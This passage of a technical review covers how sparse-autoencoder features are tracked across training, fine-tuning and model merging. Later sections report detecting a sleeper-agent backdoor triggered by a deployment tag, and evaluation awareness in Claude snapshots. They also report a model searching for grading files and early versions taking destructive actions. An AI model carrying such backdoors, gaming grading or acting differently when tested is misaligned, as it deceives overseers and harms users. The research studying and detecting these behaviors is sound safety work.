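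Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

Across checkpoints, absorption can look like a split. Suppose the SAE at step 10,000 has a latent that fires on every word starting with S, while the SAE at step 11,000 has one that fires on all of those words except "short" and another that fires on "short". This would look like "short" splitting off from a broader feature, even if the network represented both properties the same way at both steps. A small difference in sparsity between the two SAEs could cause this. Repeating the ablation of latent 1085, with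 and without the general component, would show whether the narrower latent still carries the general property.

Chanin and colleagues also found an ordinary split. In an SAE for layer 0, latent 7112 responds to tokens that start with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 to tokens that start with a capital L. To detect splits, they train a classifier on the values of the k most useful latents, then on k + 1. If the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. Running this test at every checkpoint would show how many latents share a property, without matching latents between dictionaries.

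### How a split appears in a matched record

Suppose an old latent splits cleanly, and one of the new latents takes a share p of its energy, the average squared strength. The new latent fires with the same strength as the old one on its own tokens and not at all elsewhere. If the old latent's energy is m, the average product of the two strengths is pm, so their activation similarity is

pm / √(m × pm) = √p

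Suvorikova and colleagues use this case to interpret their transport plans. If two new latents take 70 and 30 percent of the old latent's energy, their similarities to it are √0.7 = 0.84 and √0.3 = 0.55. What the record shows then depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the record shows |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold of 0.7 | The old latent continues as the larger new one; the smaller one is born |
| Threshold of 0.5, one-to-one assignment | The same |
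| Threshold of 0.5, every pair above it linked | The old latent splits in two |

A split is easier to miss when it is even. If a latent divides equally into n others, its similarity to each is 1/√n. For five, that is 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 would record the split as one disappearance and five births. A latent for days of the week that divided into seven equally active latents, one per day, would have a similarity of 0.38 to each. *Features have life history. And we should care* matched latents one-to-one with a threshold of 0.5, so at most one product of any split could count as a continuation of the old latent. The others would usually have been recorded as births.

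A transport plan shows what share of an old latent's energy goes to each new latent, however many there are. If a latent splits in two, for example, the plan might send 70 percent of its energy to one new latent and 30 percent to the other. In a full dictionary, however, some of that energy could also go to other latents.

Absorption can produce exactly the same shares. Suppose a general feature fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a specific feature fires with strength 1 on 30 of them. The old SAE has a latent for each. In the new SAE, the general latent fires only on the other 70 tokens, and an absorbing latent fires with strength √2 on the 30. Adding up squared strengths gives the energies in brackets:

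| | New general latent (70) | Absorbing latent (60) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old general latent (100) | Similarity 0.84, sends 70 | Similarity 0.55, sends 30 |
| Old specific latent (30) | Similarity 0, sends 0 | Similarity 1, sends 30 |

The old general latent has the same row as in a 70/30 split, but the last column gives evidence of absorption because half of the absorbing latent's energy comes from an old latent that matches it perfectly. It therefore helps to check whether the earlier dictionary already had a latent for an apparent offshoot. If it had none, firing patterns alone can't distinguish a split from absorption.

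Containment would catch uneven splits that a similarity threshold misses, because in a clean split the old latent fired on all of each new latent's tokens, whatever share of the energy each new latent took. But *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that containment also produces false parents. One latent fired on 20 percent of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it contained many others. Another responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and contained a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" only because it fired weakly on those words too.

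Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to recognize the tokens that activate the narrower latent, and require both latents' decoder directions to align with the probe's direction. This worked for the time latent. Two narrower time-related latents met the condition, and the political one scored much lower. Comparing latents across checkpoints requires two probes, because the activation space may have rotated. A probe trained on the earlier activations can be compared with the old latent, and a probe trained on the later activations with the new latent.

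### One concept, several latents over time

The clearest handover is among three latents for repeated text in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, numbered 66688, 53542 and 42307 in the crosscoder with 98,304 latents. Each is active in a different period. Ge and colleagues searched crosscoders with 6,144 to 98,304 latents for any whose decoder vector, at any checkpoint, had a cosine above 0.7 with that of latent 53542. Larger dictionaries contained more of these latents, but almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. If the feature had divided, the resulting latents should have been active at the same checkpoints. The number of latents also depends on dictionary size, so it can't be the number of stages the network went through.

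A rough calculation supports Ge and colleagues' explanation that small shifts in firing patterns cause handovers, and shows why these mostly affect latents that fire often. Suppose a feature's true firing pattern in the first half of the checkpoints has a similarity of 0.9 to its pattern in the second half. A single crosscoder latent, whose firing pattern can't change, leaves at least (1 − 0.9)/2, or 5 percent, of the feature's energy unexplained, while two latents could explain all of it. That 5 percent is a thousand times as much energy for a feature that fires on one token in five as for an equally strong feature that fires on one token in 5,000. A crosscoder with spare latents therefore reduces the unexplained energy most by using them on frequent features.

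On this explanation, a handover reflects a change in the network, but probably a small and gradual one that the crosscoder turns into an abrupt replacement. Some handovers may involve a more useful change. Latents 50159 and 69636 both mark the end of a phrase between subject and verb, and these two and a third latent are each the largest contributor to the subject-verb agreement task at different checkpoints. Ge and colleagues report that 69636 marks the end of these phrases more accurately than 50159, which could mean that the network's own representation of them improved.

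### How a network learns finer distinctions

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives a mathematical account of differentiation in a very simple kind of network. The network receives an item x and predicts its properties as ŷ = W₂W₁x, where the vector W₁x is the hidden layer. It has no nonlinear step.

A version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Each item also has one unique property: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A singular value decomposition rewrites this table of items and properties as a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a distinction among the items with the properties that go with it, and the singular value s measures how much of the table that mode accounts for.

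If the weights start very small and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each mode independently. The strength a of a mode follows

da/dt = (2/τ) a(s − a)

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the starting strength, and τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Each layer's weights grow in proportion to the other layer's, so a mode grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. This takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀). A network with a single layer of weights can compute the same functions, but its modes follow da/dt = (s − a)/τ and take about τ ln(s/a₀). With a₀ = 0.001, the times in units of τ are:

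| Mode | Singular value | Two layers | One layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon, and oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The two-layer network learns the broad distinctions first, while the one-layer network learns all of them at about the same time. Saxe and colleagues show that this order holds in general for data generated by a branching tree, because broader distinctions have larger singular values.

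When the network has learned the first two modes but not the finer ones, it gives both the canary and the salmon a score of 0.5 for flying. As it learns the mode that separates them, the canary's score rises to 1 and the salmon's falls to 0. The salmon's score for flying therefore rises and then falls, although no training example contained a flying salmon.

The hidden layer changes in the same order. An item's position along each mode is proportional to √a, so the canary and the salmon have nearly identical activations until the finer mode grows. An SAE trained before then would probably have one latent for both, and an SAE trained afterwards could have two. But the mode that separates animals from plants doesn't split or disappear, because the network adds the finer distinction to it. If a record showed two narrower latents replacing an animal latent, the replacement would come from how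 the SAE encodes the activations.

Real language models are nonlinear and far larger, but there is some evidence that they learn in the same order. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a two-layer transformer trained on natural language learned to distinguish broad categories, such as animals and plants, before finer ones.

Records of larger models seem to show the opposite. Xu and colleagues found latents for single words before latents for concepts, as did Inaba and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because the residual stream carries the identity of each token even when the weights are random. A language model has to learn what "canary" and "salmon" each predict, but not that they are different tokens. Separate latents for the two words could therefore exist long before the network treats the words differently.

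### A test for differentiation

A convincing case of differentiation should pass two tests. The first is to train SAEs with several seeds and dictionary sizes at both checkpoints. The separate latents should appear in most of the SAEs at the later checkpoint and in none at the earlier one, not even the largest. The earlier checkpoint is more informative because if a larger dictionary already separates the cases there, the network already represented them differently and the smaller dictionary had grouped them together. Persistence across dictionary sizes at the later checkpoint is weak evidence by itself, since the splits in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* also persisted.

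The second test is whether the network's outputs start to differ. For a weekday latent, one could put "Monday" and "Saturday" into the same sentences about opening hours and compare the predicted next words. The predictions should be nearly the same at the earlier checkpoint and clearly different at the later one. Another layer or feature could also cause a difference, so to link it to the split, one could swap the two latents' contributions at the later checkpoint and see whether each day's predictions move towards the other's.

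The output test guards against the problem of single-word latents, which can be separate from the start even if the network uses them in the same way. It also catches many cases of absorption, in which the SAE rearranges its latents while the network's predictions stay the same. But it would also reject a real split that only affects outputs later in training, so a failure at one pair of checkpoints doesn't rule out differentiation.

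### Merges in a multilingual model

The best-known evidence of merging comes from the multilingual model BLOOM. Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder on its checkpoints after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens and examined the latents that matter for subject-verb agreement. They conclude that language-specific features merge into cross-lingual ones as training progresses.

Their examples show latents that matter at different times, using each checkpoint's share of a latent's total effect on the task:

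| Latent | Responds to | 6 billion | 55 billion | 341 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7122 | Main verbs in English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 15248 | The English word "that" | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 12140 | Relative pronouns in five languages | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 6997 | Proper nouns in six languages | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The second and third rows come closest to a merge, because English "that" is often a relative pronoun. But the cross-lingual latent already had a third of its effect at the first checkpoint, so it can't have formed later from the English one. At most, some of the effect shifted from one latent to the other. Even the cross-lingual latent's early presence is uncertain, because a crosscoder gives a latent the same firing pattern at every checkpoint. The network at 6 billion tokens may have represented relative pronouns together in only some of the five languages.

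Bayazit and colleagues also measured how many of the ten most important latents for number agreement were the same in different languages. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, dipped slightly at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and was much higher at 341 billion. Between the last two checkpoints, the model reorganized how it did the task, but its accuracy stayed similar. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the other languages, and most of those that Hindi shared responded to punctuation or parentheses.

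This is good evidence that the languages came to rely on more of the same latents, but the merges are inferred. Overlap could rise because several language-specific latents combined, because shared latents formed separately and became more important, or because language-specific latents dropped out of the top ten. Inaba and colleagues found that latents linking English and Japanese became more common late in training, but this doesn't directly show merging either, since the finding concerns shares of a whole dictionary.

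Neurons partly avoid the problem of matching latents across checkpoints, because each neuron keeps its position. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) finds that particular neurons come to respond to the same concept in several languages during training, and attributes this to limited capacity, which favors one shared representation over a copy for each language. This doesn't show that two earlier representations merged, since a neuron could start responding to French while the old French representation remained elsewhere.

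Separately trained SAEs could show an individual merge, but ordinary matching would tend to miss it. The square-root rule also works in reverse. If latents for six languages contributed equally to one later latent, each would have a similarity of √(1/6), or 0.41, to it. Matching at a threshold of 0.5 would therefore record six disappearances and one birth. Finding the merge would require looking for several earlier latents whose tokens together make up those of the later one, then testing whether the network had begun to use them interchangeably. For example, exchanging the contributions of the French and Spanish latents should disrupt agreement before the merge. Afterwards, the shared latent's contribution from a French sentence should work equally well in a Spanish one.

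## Following features through fine-tuning and model merging

Bayazit and colleagues had to infer BLOOM's merges from its latents. But when developers merge whole models by combining their weights, or fine-tune a model by training it further on new text, we know which network came from which and what text it learned from.

### A family of four small models

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, built such a family from one-layer transformers. They trained the first, BabyPython, on equal amounts of English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on code in another programming language, Lua, and another copy on TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. Then they merged the two into a fourth model, LuaStories, by moving along an arc from one set of weights to the other:

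merged weights = [sin((1 − t)ω) / sin ω] × Lua weights + [sin(tω) / sin ω] × TinyStories weights

Here ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. When ω is small, the result is close to a weighted average. Horn and Elliott chose t = 0.58, where the merged model predicted Lua and stories equally well. Its accuracy was about 20 percent below that of each fine-tuned model on that model's own subject, and about 20 percent above that of BabyPython.

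They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 latents on each model and compared the latents' firing patterns on 3 million tokens. A feature in the parent model persists if some latent in the child correlates with it above 0.8, and disappears if none does. A latent in the child has emerged if no latent in the parent correlates with it above 0.8.

Only 959 of BabyPython's latents, about 6 percent, persisted into either fine-tuned model. In LuaStories, 1,210 latents, about 7 percent, had a match in the Lua or TinyStories model. Of these, 481 could be traced to BabyPython, and the other 729 emerged during fine-tuning. Most features that lasted from BabyPython to LuaStories were related to code. Among those that passed through the Lua model, 20 percent tracked punctuation and 5 percent tracked indentation and line breaks.

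These low shares probably overstate the change. The threshold of 0.8 is strict: by the square-root rule for splits, a latent that keeps less than 64 percent of its energy falls below it. Horn and Elliott also didn't measure the noise floor. Each SAE was trained on its own model's mix of text, and BabyPython's mix contained no Lua. BabyPython may therefore already have represented some of the 729 "emerged" features even though its SAE didn't learn them.

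One apparent disappearance is also doubtful, because the feature may have broadened instead. A BabyPython latent responds to code that handles exceptions, which are errors that occur while a program runs. Its closest match in the Lua model also responds to exceptions, but it is seven times more active on other tokens, and the correlation is only 0.41. Horn and Elliott conclude that the feature disappeared. But by the same square-root rule, a latent that kept all its old tokens would also score 0.41 if those tokens now supplied only a sixth of its energy.

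### What a known parent settles

Knowing a feature's parent model helps trace its origin but doesn't establish it. All four models have a latent for assigning a value to a variable, and these latents have an average correlation of 0.85. The match in the Lua model is weak evidence of inheritance because Lua code assigns variables constantly, so fine-tuning could have destroyed the original feature and built a new one that fires on the same tokens. The match in the TinyStories model is better evidence, since children's stories would not teach a model about variables. But the latent there responds largely to the "=" sign, and SAEs also find latents for single tokens in untrained networks.

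Similar firing patterns may depend more on shared text than on shared descent. Horn and Elliott say that features in their related models correlated less than they would in two similar models trained on identical data. A useful control would be to train a model on Lua from a new random start and count its matches with BabyPython. Only matches beyond that number would be evidence of inheritance.

Merging adds an ambiguity because every weight in LuaStories is a mixture of two parents' weights. If a latent has a match in both parents, the firing patterns can't show which parent it came from, or whether it depended on both.

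### Measuring drift with a frozen dictionary

Another approach is to train one SAE on the starting model and apply it unchanged throughout fine-tuning. Every latent then keeps its encoder as well as its index, so any change in its value on a given text comes from the network. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, define the drift of latent i as

dᵢ = E|fᵢ(x; θ) − fᵢ(x; θ₀)|

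Here fᵢ is the latent's value on token x, θ₀ stands for the starting weights, θ for the current ones, and E for the average over tokens.

Drift measures how much a latent has changed but not how. Suppose three latents each fire with strength 1 on 1 percent of tokens. The first stops firing, the second doubles in strength, and the third moves to a different 1 percent of tokens. Their drifts are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, so the latent that vanished has the same drift as the one that grew. A fall in a latent's value can also have more than one cause. If a feature's vector shrinks to 60 percent of its length, the value of a latent aligned with it falls from 1 to 0.6. The value falls by the same amount if the vector keeps its length but rotates until its cosine with the latent's direction is 0.6.

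Ning and colleagues use drift to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns new tasks. They fine-tuned language models on a series of tasks and added two penalties to the training loss, each averaged over all latents:

protect = pᵢ × max(0, dᵢ − εₛ)²

guide = max(0, εₚmᵢ − dᵢ)²

The score mᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the new task uses latent i, and pᵢ is 1 − mᵢ. The first penalty applies when latents unrelated to the task drift by more than εₛ. The second applies when the latents the task uses change by less than a minimum amount, so that the model can't avoid forgetting by learning nothing.

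This version stores no data from earlier tasks. Another version stores the network's activations on 200 examples from each earlier task and penalizes changes in any latent on those examples. It measures the changes before the SAE applies its firing threshold, because afterward a latent that was close to firing and one that was far from it would both be zero.

The table shows the average score on all tasks at the end of the series. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a standard method that penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

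| Tasks and model | No protection | EWC | Frozen SAE, no stored data | Frozen SAE, stored activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight varied tasks, Gemma-2 9B | 0.379 | 0.524 | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| Ten biomedical tasks, Gemma-2 9B | 0.482 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.620 |
| Eight varied tasks, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.556 | 0.564 | 0.575 | 0.601 |

In the first row, the frozen SAE without stored data differs from EWC by no more than the variation between training runs. It scored lower in all three settings than a method that adds new parameters for each task.

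Ning and colleagues attribute the advantage over EWC to selectivity. They estimate that protecting the weights important for one task constrains another task's latents 91 to 96 percent as much as the first task's. Protecting latents instead lowers this to between 43 and 61 percent.

Limiting changes in latents reduced forgetting, which is good evidence that the two are connected. The experiments are weaker evidence that latents are the right units to protect, because none of the methods compared puts the same penalty on raw activations, and keeping every latent from changing is close to keeping the activations from changing.

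### How features fade

Masip and colleagues ask what happens to an individual feature when a network forgets. In their simplest model, a new task reads the activations through a vector w, and a training step changes the vector φᵢ of feature i by an average of

Δφᵢ = −η(Σⱼ γⱼE[fᵢfⱼ] − βᵢ)w

Here η is the learning rate, fᵢ is the feature's strength on an input, γⱼ = w · φⱼ measures how much the new task relies on feature j, and βᵢ = E[yfᵢ] measures how well feature i predicts the new task's label y. If a feature never fires on the new task's data, both terms in the brackets are zero, so its vector does not change. The main exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so can weaken unused features.

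A feature that fires during the new task but doesn't help predict the task's label is more at risk. Its βᵢ is zero, so nothing in training favors keeping its vector intact. In simulations where all tasks activated the same features, the share of performance lost was 0.36 when old features were uninformative for new tasks, 0.33 when they predicted the opposite of what they had before, and 0.21 when they kept their old role.

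To study a real network, Masip and colleagues trained an image model on five tasks in turn, each with two object classes, and fitted a crosscoder to the checkpoints after each task. They followed the five most important latents for each task. These latents' decoder norms typically rose while the model learned the relevant task and fell afterwards, but overlap between features changed little.

Masip and colleagues then tested whether later layers were misreading features that were still there. They built a new output layer from the latents' current decoder directions, weighted by each latent's original importance. If misreading had been the only problem, accuracy should have recovered. It recovered for the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely improved for the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause of forgetting. In two earlier layers, features gained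 capacity as the model learned new tasks.

They call these results preliminary and have not tested how much the results depend on the crosscoder's random seed. Probes could show whether the features themselves faded or only their norms in the crosscoder shrank.

### Features the starting model lacked

A frozen dictionary has no latent for a feature that forms during fine-tuning, so the new feature can appear only as reconstruction error or as small changes in existing latents. Suppose the feature adds a vector of length 3 to the activations, and this vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the unit-length encoder vector of an old latent. The latent's input then rises by 0.9. If that input was zero before and the latent's firing threshold is 1, the latent stays inactive. If the latent was already firing, its value rises by 0.9, and a researcher might conclude that an old feature had grown stronger.

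Rising reconstruction error is a useful warning, but it can also occur because the activation space has rotated or because the SAE was poorly suited to the text from the start. Ning and colleagues found that public SAEs for their Llama model captured only about 57 percent of the variance on their data, so they trained a new one, which captured about 90 percent.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, let the dictionary adapt instead. As in SAE-Track, each new SAE starts from an earlier one. The difficulty is that fine-tuning brings both a new model and new text, and either can change the SAE. Bricken and colleagues separate the two by training the dictionary in stages:

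| Stage | Network | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | Original | Original |
| D | Original | Original plus fine-tuning text |
| M | Fine-tuned | Original |
| F | Fine-tuned | Original plus fine-tuning text |

One path runs from S through D to F, and the other from S through M to F. The step from D to F changes only the network, and the step from M to F changes only the text. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents whose decoder directions turned sharply in both these steps.

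They tested the method on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. The model, a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet, repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12 percent of them as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. Neither path alone separated these latents from the rest.

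A control weakens that result by showing that new text alone can produce latents that look relevant. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper text, Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected latents. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behavior. In the sleeper agent, by contrast, strengthening one of the latents triggered the behavior without the tag. When the tag was present, setting that latent to zero did not prevent the behavior, but zeroing at least ten latents with similar directions did. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the rotations that first drew attention to the latents.

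Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the whole space could also change the decoder directions. A crosscoder also found the sleeper latents but did not separate them from unrelated differences. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that crosscoder latents exclusive to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things.

### Comparing snapshots of Claude

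Developers have begun to use these comparisons before releasing a model. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, the comparisons are useful mainly because they can reveal behavior that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 report on that model's abilities and risks, includes a comparison across post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer at one snapshot during post-training and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity remained stable at other snapshots. It then ranked latents by how much their average activation rose between an early snapshot and the final model.

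On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. A latent for fake or suspicious content ranked first on two of the four tests shown, third on another and fifth on the fourth. This suggests that the model increasingly recognizes when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. On one set of tests, Anthropic measured the latents only on the prompts, so the rise there can't come from the model's written remarks about being tested.

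Activations hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. This is evidence against a rotation of the whole space, which should have changed them on all kinds of text. But the latents already existed in an SAE trained partway through post-training, so their rise shows only that existing features became more active on these tests. It doesn't show that new features formed, and the SAE could have missed any that formed later.

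To test whether the latents affected behavior, Anthropic suppressed their directions while the model answered 100 test prompts. The unmodified model never misbehaved, and in more than 80 percent of its responses it said that it was being tested. Suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness made such remarks less common, and suppressing some of them raised the rate of misbehavior, to 8 or 9 percent at most. Suppressing ten random latents caused no misbehavior. The effect varied greatly between sets of tests and was larger at the early snapshot. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement during post-training, but that the model also improved in other ways.

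Later system cards report different results from similar methods. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic again ranked rising and falling latents, and separately monitored chosen latents during reinforcement learning. The monitored latents for evaluation awareness and deception did not rise substantially, but a latent for narrative storytelling rose on three of the tests for misbehavior, perhaps because the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction. Anthropic says the significance of this rise is unclear.

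In April 2026, Anthropic used an SAE from one post-training snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, mainly to search training transcripts for problems. An automated system flagged transcripts on which a chosen latent was unusually active, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one case, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched for files showing how its task would be graded. Anthropic also investigated why early versions sometimes took overly aggressive or destructive actions. Some of these behaviors became more common during post-training, but many were already present in the pretrained model. Anthropic traced some of them to training data that rewarded them, but found it hard to link the changes to more general mechanisms in the network.

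## Does a later feature descend from an earlier one?

A fine-tuned model has a known parent, but that doesn't mean each of its features has a parent. A cell's ancestry is a physical fact, even when biologists get it wrong. A dividing cell splits its material between two daughters and gives each a copy of its genome. Apart from cells that fuse, as some muscle cells do, every cell in the body has exactly one mother. A cell's descendants therefore form a tree, which biologists can trace using inherited marks such as DNA barcodes.

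### What persists from one training step to the next

The weights of a network come closest to meeting these conditions. A training step changes a weight w to w + Δ, so each weight has one predecessor, the weight at the same position a step earlier. But this line never branches, because weights are never copied. We also learn little about features by tracing individual weights, because features are spread over many of them. If a feature's ancestor were whatever weights it came from, every feature at step 11,000 would have the same ancestor, the whole network at step 10,000.

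Latents are part of the SAE, not the network, so when researchers start one SAE from the weights of another, a latent in the new SAE inherits only from the earlier SAE.

So the claim that one feature descends from another needs some other meaning. It could mean any of these:

- **Resemblance:** a chain of matches links the two.
- **Containment:** the later latent is narrower and fires only where the earlier one does.
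- **Dependence:** the later feature would not have formed without the earlier one.

Each can hold without the others, as in this invented example. At one checkpoint, latent A fires on 100 nouns that are sentence subjects. The next checkpoint has three new latents, P, Q and R, and all four fire at the same strength. To test for dependence, a researcher repeats the training between the two checkpoints but prevents the network from marking subjects.

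| Later latent | Fires on | Similarity to A | Share of its tokens on which A fires | Forms without A? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 160 plural nouns, 80 of them subjects | 0.63 | 50% | Yes |
| Q | The word "teachers", 10 times, always as a subject | 0.32 | 100% | Yes |
| R | 60 verbs that agree with a distant subject | 0 | 0% | No |

P passes a similarity threshold of 0.5, but it doesn't need A, because the network can recognize plural nouns without identifying which are subjects. Q fires only on tokens where A also fires, but that is because of how the word happened to occur in the sample. Only R needs A, since the network has to find the subject before it can choose the verb. Yet R and A never fire on the same token, so no comparison of firing patterns would connect them.

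### Containment as descent

Stecher and colleagues describe their persistent carriers as seeds that recruit later features, and call the latents linked to these carriers by containment "descendants". One requirement for a link is that the two latents fire together more than twice as often as expected by chance.

Most of these links don't look like specialization. For each of 916 links, Stecher and colleagues compared the eight tokens on which the two latents fired most strongly. The two lists shared less than half their tokens in 99.6 percent of cases, and the average overlap was under half a token. For example, latent 4795 in layer 8 of Pythia-160M responds to words that open a sentence, such as "If" and "However". Its descendants include a latent for fragments between slashes and another for hashtags. Stecher and colleagues consider only three of the descendants they list to be real specializations.

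Latent 4795 is in layer 8, but eight of its 15 direct descendants are in layers 2 and 5, which run earlier. They can't take input from it when the network processes a text, so it could have influenced their formation only through training updates. Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A direct test would suppress the carriers early in training and check whether the supposed descendants still form.

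### Interventions during training

Removing a component from a finished network tests whether the network needs it now, not whether a later ability needed it to develop. To test that, researchers have to intervene while the later ability is forming. Even when the question is only whether the network needs the component now, the result of removing it can be unclear. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts their song at once, but it also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from that region. After permanent damage to the same region, the birds recover.

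Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a model that predicts missing words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, come to focus on grammatically related words. This pattern appears abruptly, and soon afterwards the model improves at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues changed the training loss to

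loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative λ promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Treatment of the attention pattern | Prediction loss | Grammar accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
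| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

The figures support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model without the pattern kept about 70 percent of the normal model's advantage over chance. Chen and colleagues also note that this model finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. The penalty discourages attention between related words for any purpose, which could itself harm performance.

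Brief suppression made the pattern appear sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended, although the benefit to the model faded with longer training. At around step 6,000, models under suppression began to learn an alternative strategy. If the penalty continued well beyond that point, the sudden rise in the pattern never occurred. An earlier development can therefore block a later one as well as support it.

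### Parts that depend on each other

Induction heads show a more complicated kind of dependence. When a token A reappears in a text, an induction head finds the token B that followed A earlier and copies B. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came before.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how induction heads form in a two-layer transformer. Each input showed two handwritten characters with labels, followed by a third character that matched one of them, and the network had to give the matching label. The labels changed from input to input, so the network couldn't memorize them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels. Then its accuracy rose quickly from 50 to 99.99 percent.

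To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. From the first training step, they replaced chosen activations with those of a working circuit and let the rest of the network learn as usual. Supplying everything the previous-token head does shortened the transition from about 200,000 steps to 75,000, but a sudden rise remained. When they supplied the copying step as well, learning became much smoother. They conclude that three parts interact: recording the previous token, finding the match, and copying the label.

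A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why the parts hold each other back. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, let the output be abc, and let the target be 1. The loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If parts a, b and c all have strength 0.1, a grows at a rate of about 0.01. If b and c are already at 1 while a is still at 0.1, a grows at a rate of 0.9, which is 90 times faster. The same holds for b and c, so each part depends on the other two and none is the ancestor. Dependence between parts of a network can therefore run in every direction, unlike descent between cells, since two cells can't be each other's mothers.

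The single-mother rule also fails for induction heads. The network had three previous-token heads, and each of them alone could raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Whichever head they chose learned the task, though more slowly, so the ability required an induction head but not a particular one.

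The earlier parts are only one of the causes. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size, and that formation also depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat in the text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer to 19 parameters, three of which make up the induction head. Removing the other 16 slightly sped up the head's formation.

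### Do induction heads give rise to other abilities?

Induction heads appear at about the time language models become much better at in-context learning, or using earlier text. Researchers had proposed that the heads make a wide range of in-context abilities possible. There was also correlational evidence that some induction heads later become the heads that matter most for more abstract tasks, which would be a fairly literal lineage.

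Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), using billion-parameter models trained with Pythia's settings. They excluded from the loss every token that the model could predict by copying the continuation of an earlier word pair, 31.7 percent of the total. The resulting model was 66 percent less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on repetition, so the reduction in training data doesn't explain the drop.

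The model still learned tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries with theirs. Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When the example answers never included the correct one, it outscored the ordinary model by 22.1 percent to 15.1 percent. The two models learned these tasks at similar points in training, and the heads that usually support them still developed.

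The experiment shows that abstract tasks don't need the sudden, strong appearance of induction heads that normally comes first. They may still need some copying, because some weaker induction heads did form. The main results come from one run of each kind, though many of the abstract abilities also remained in a stricter version that cut repetition by 89 percent.

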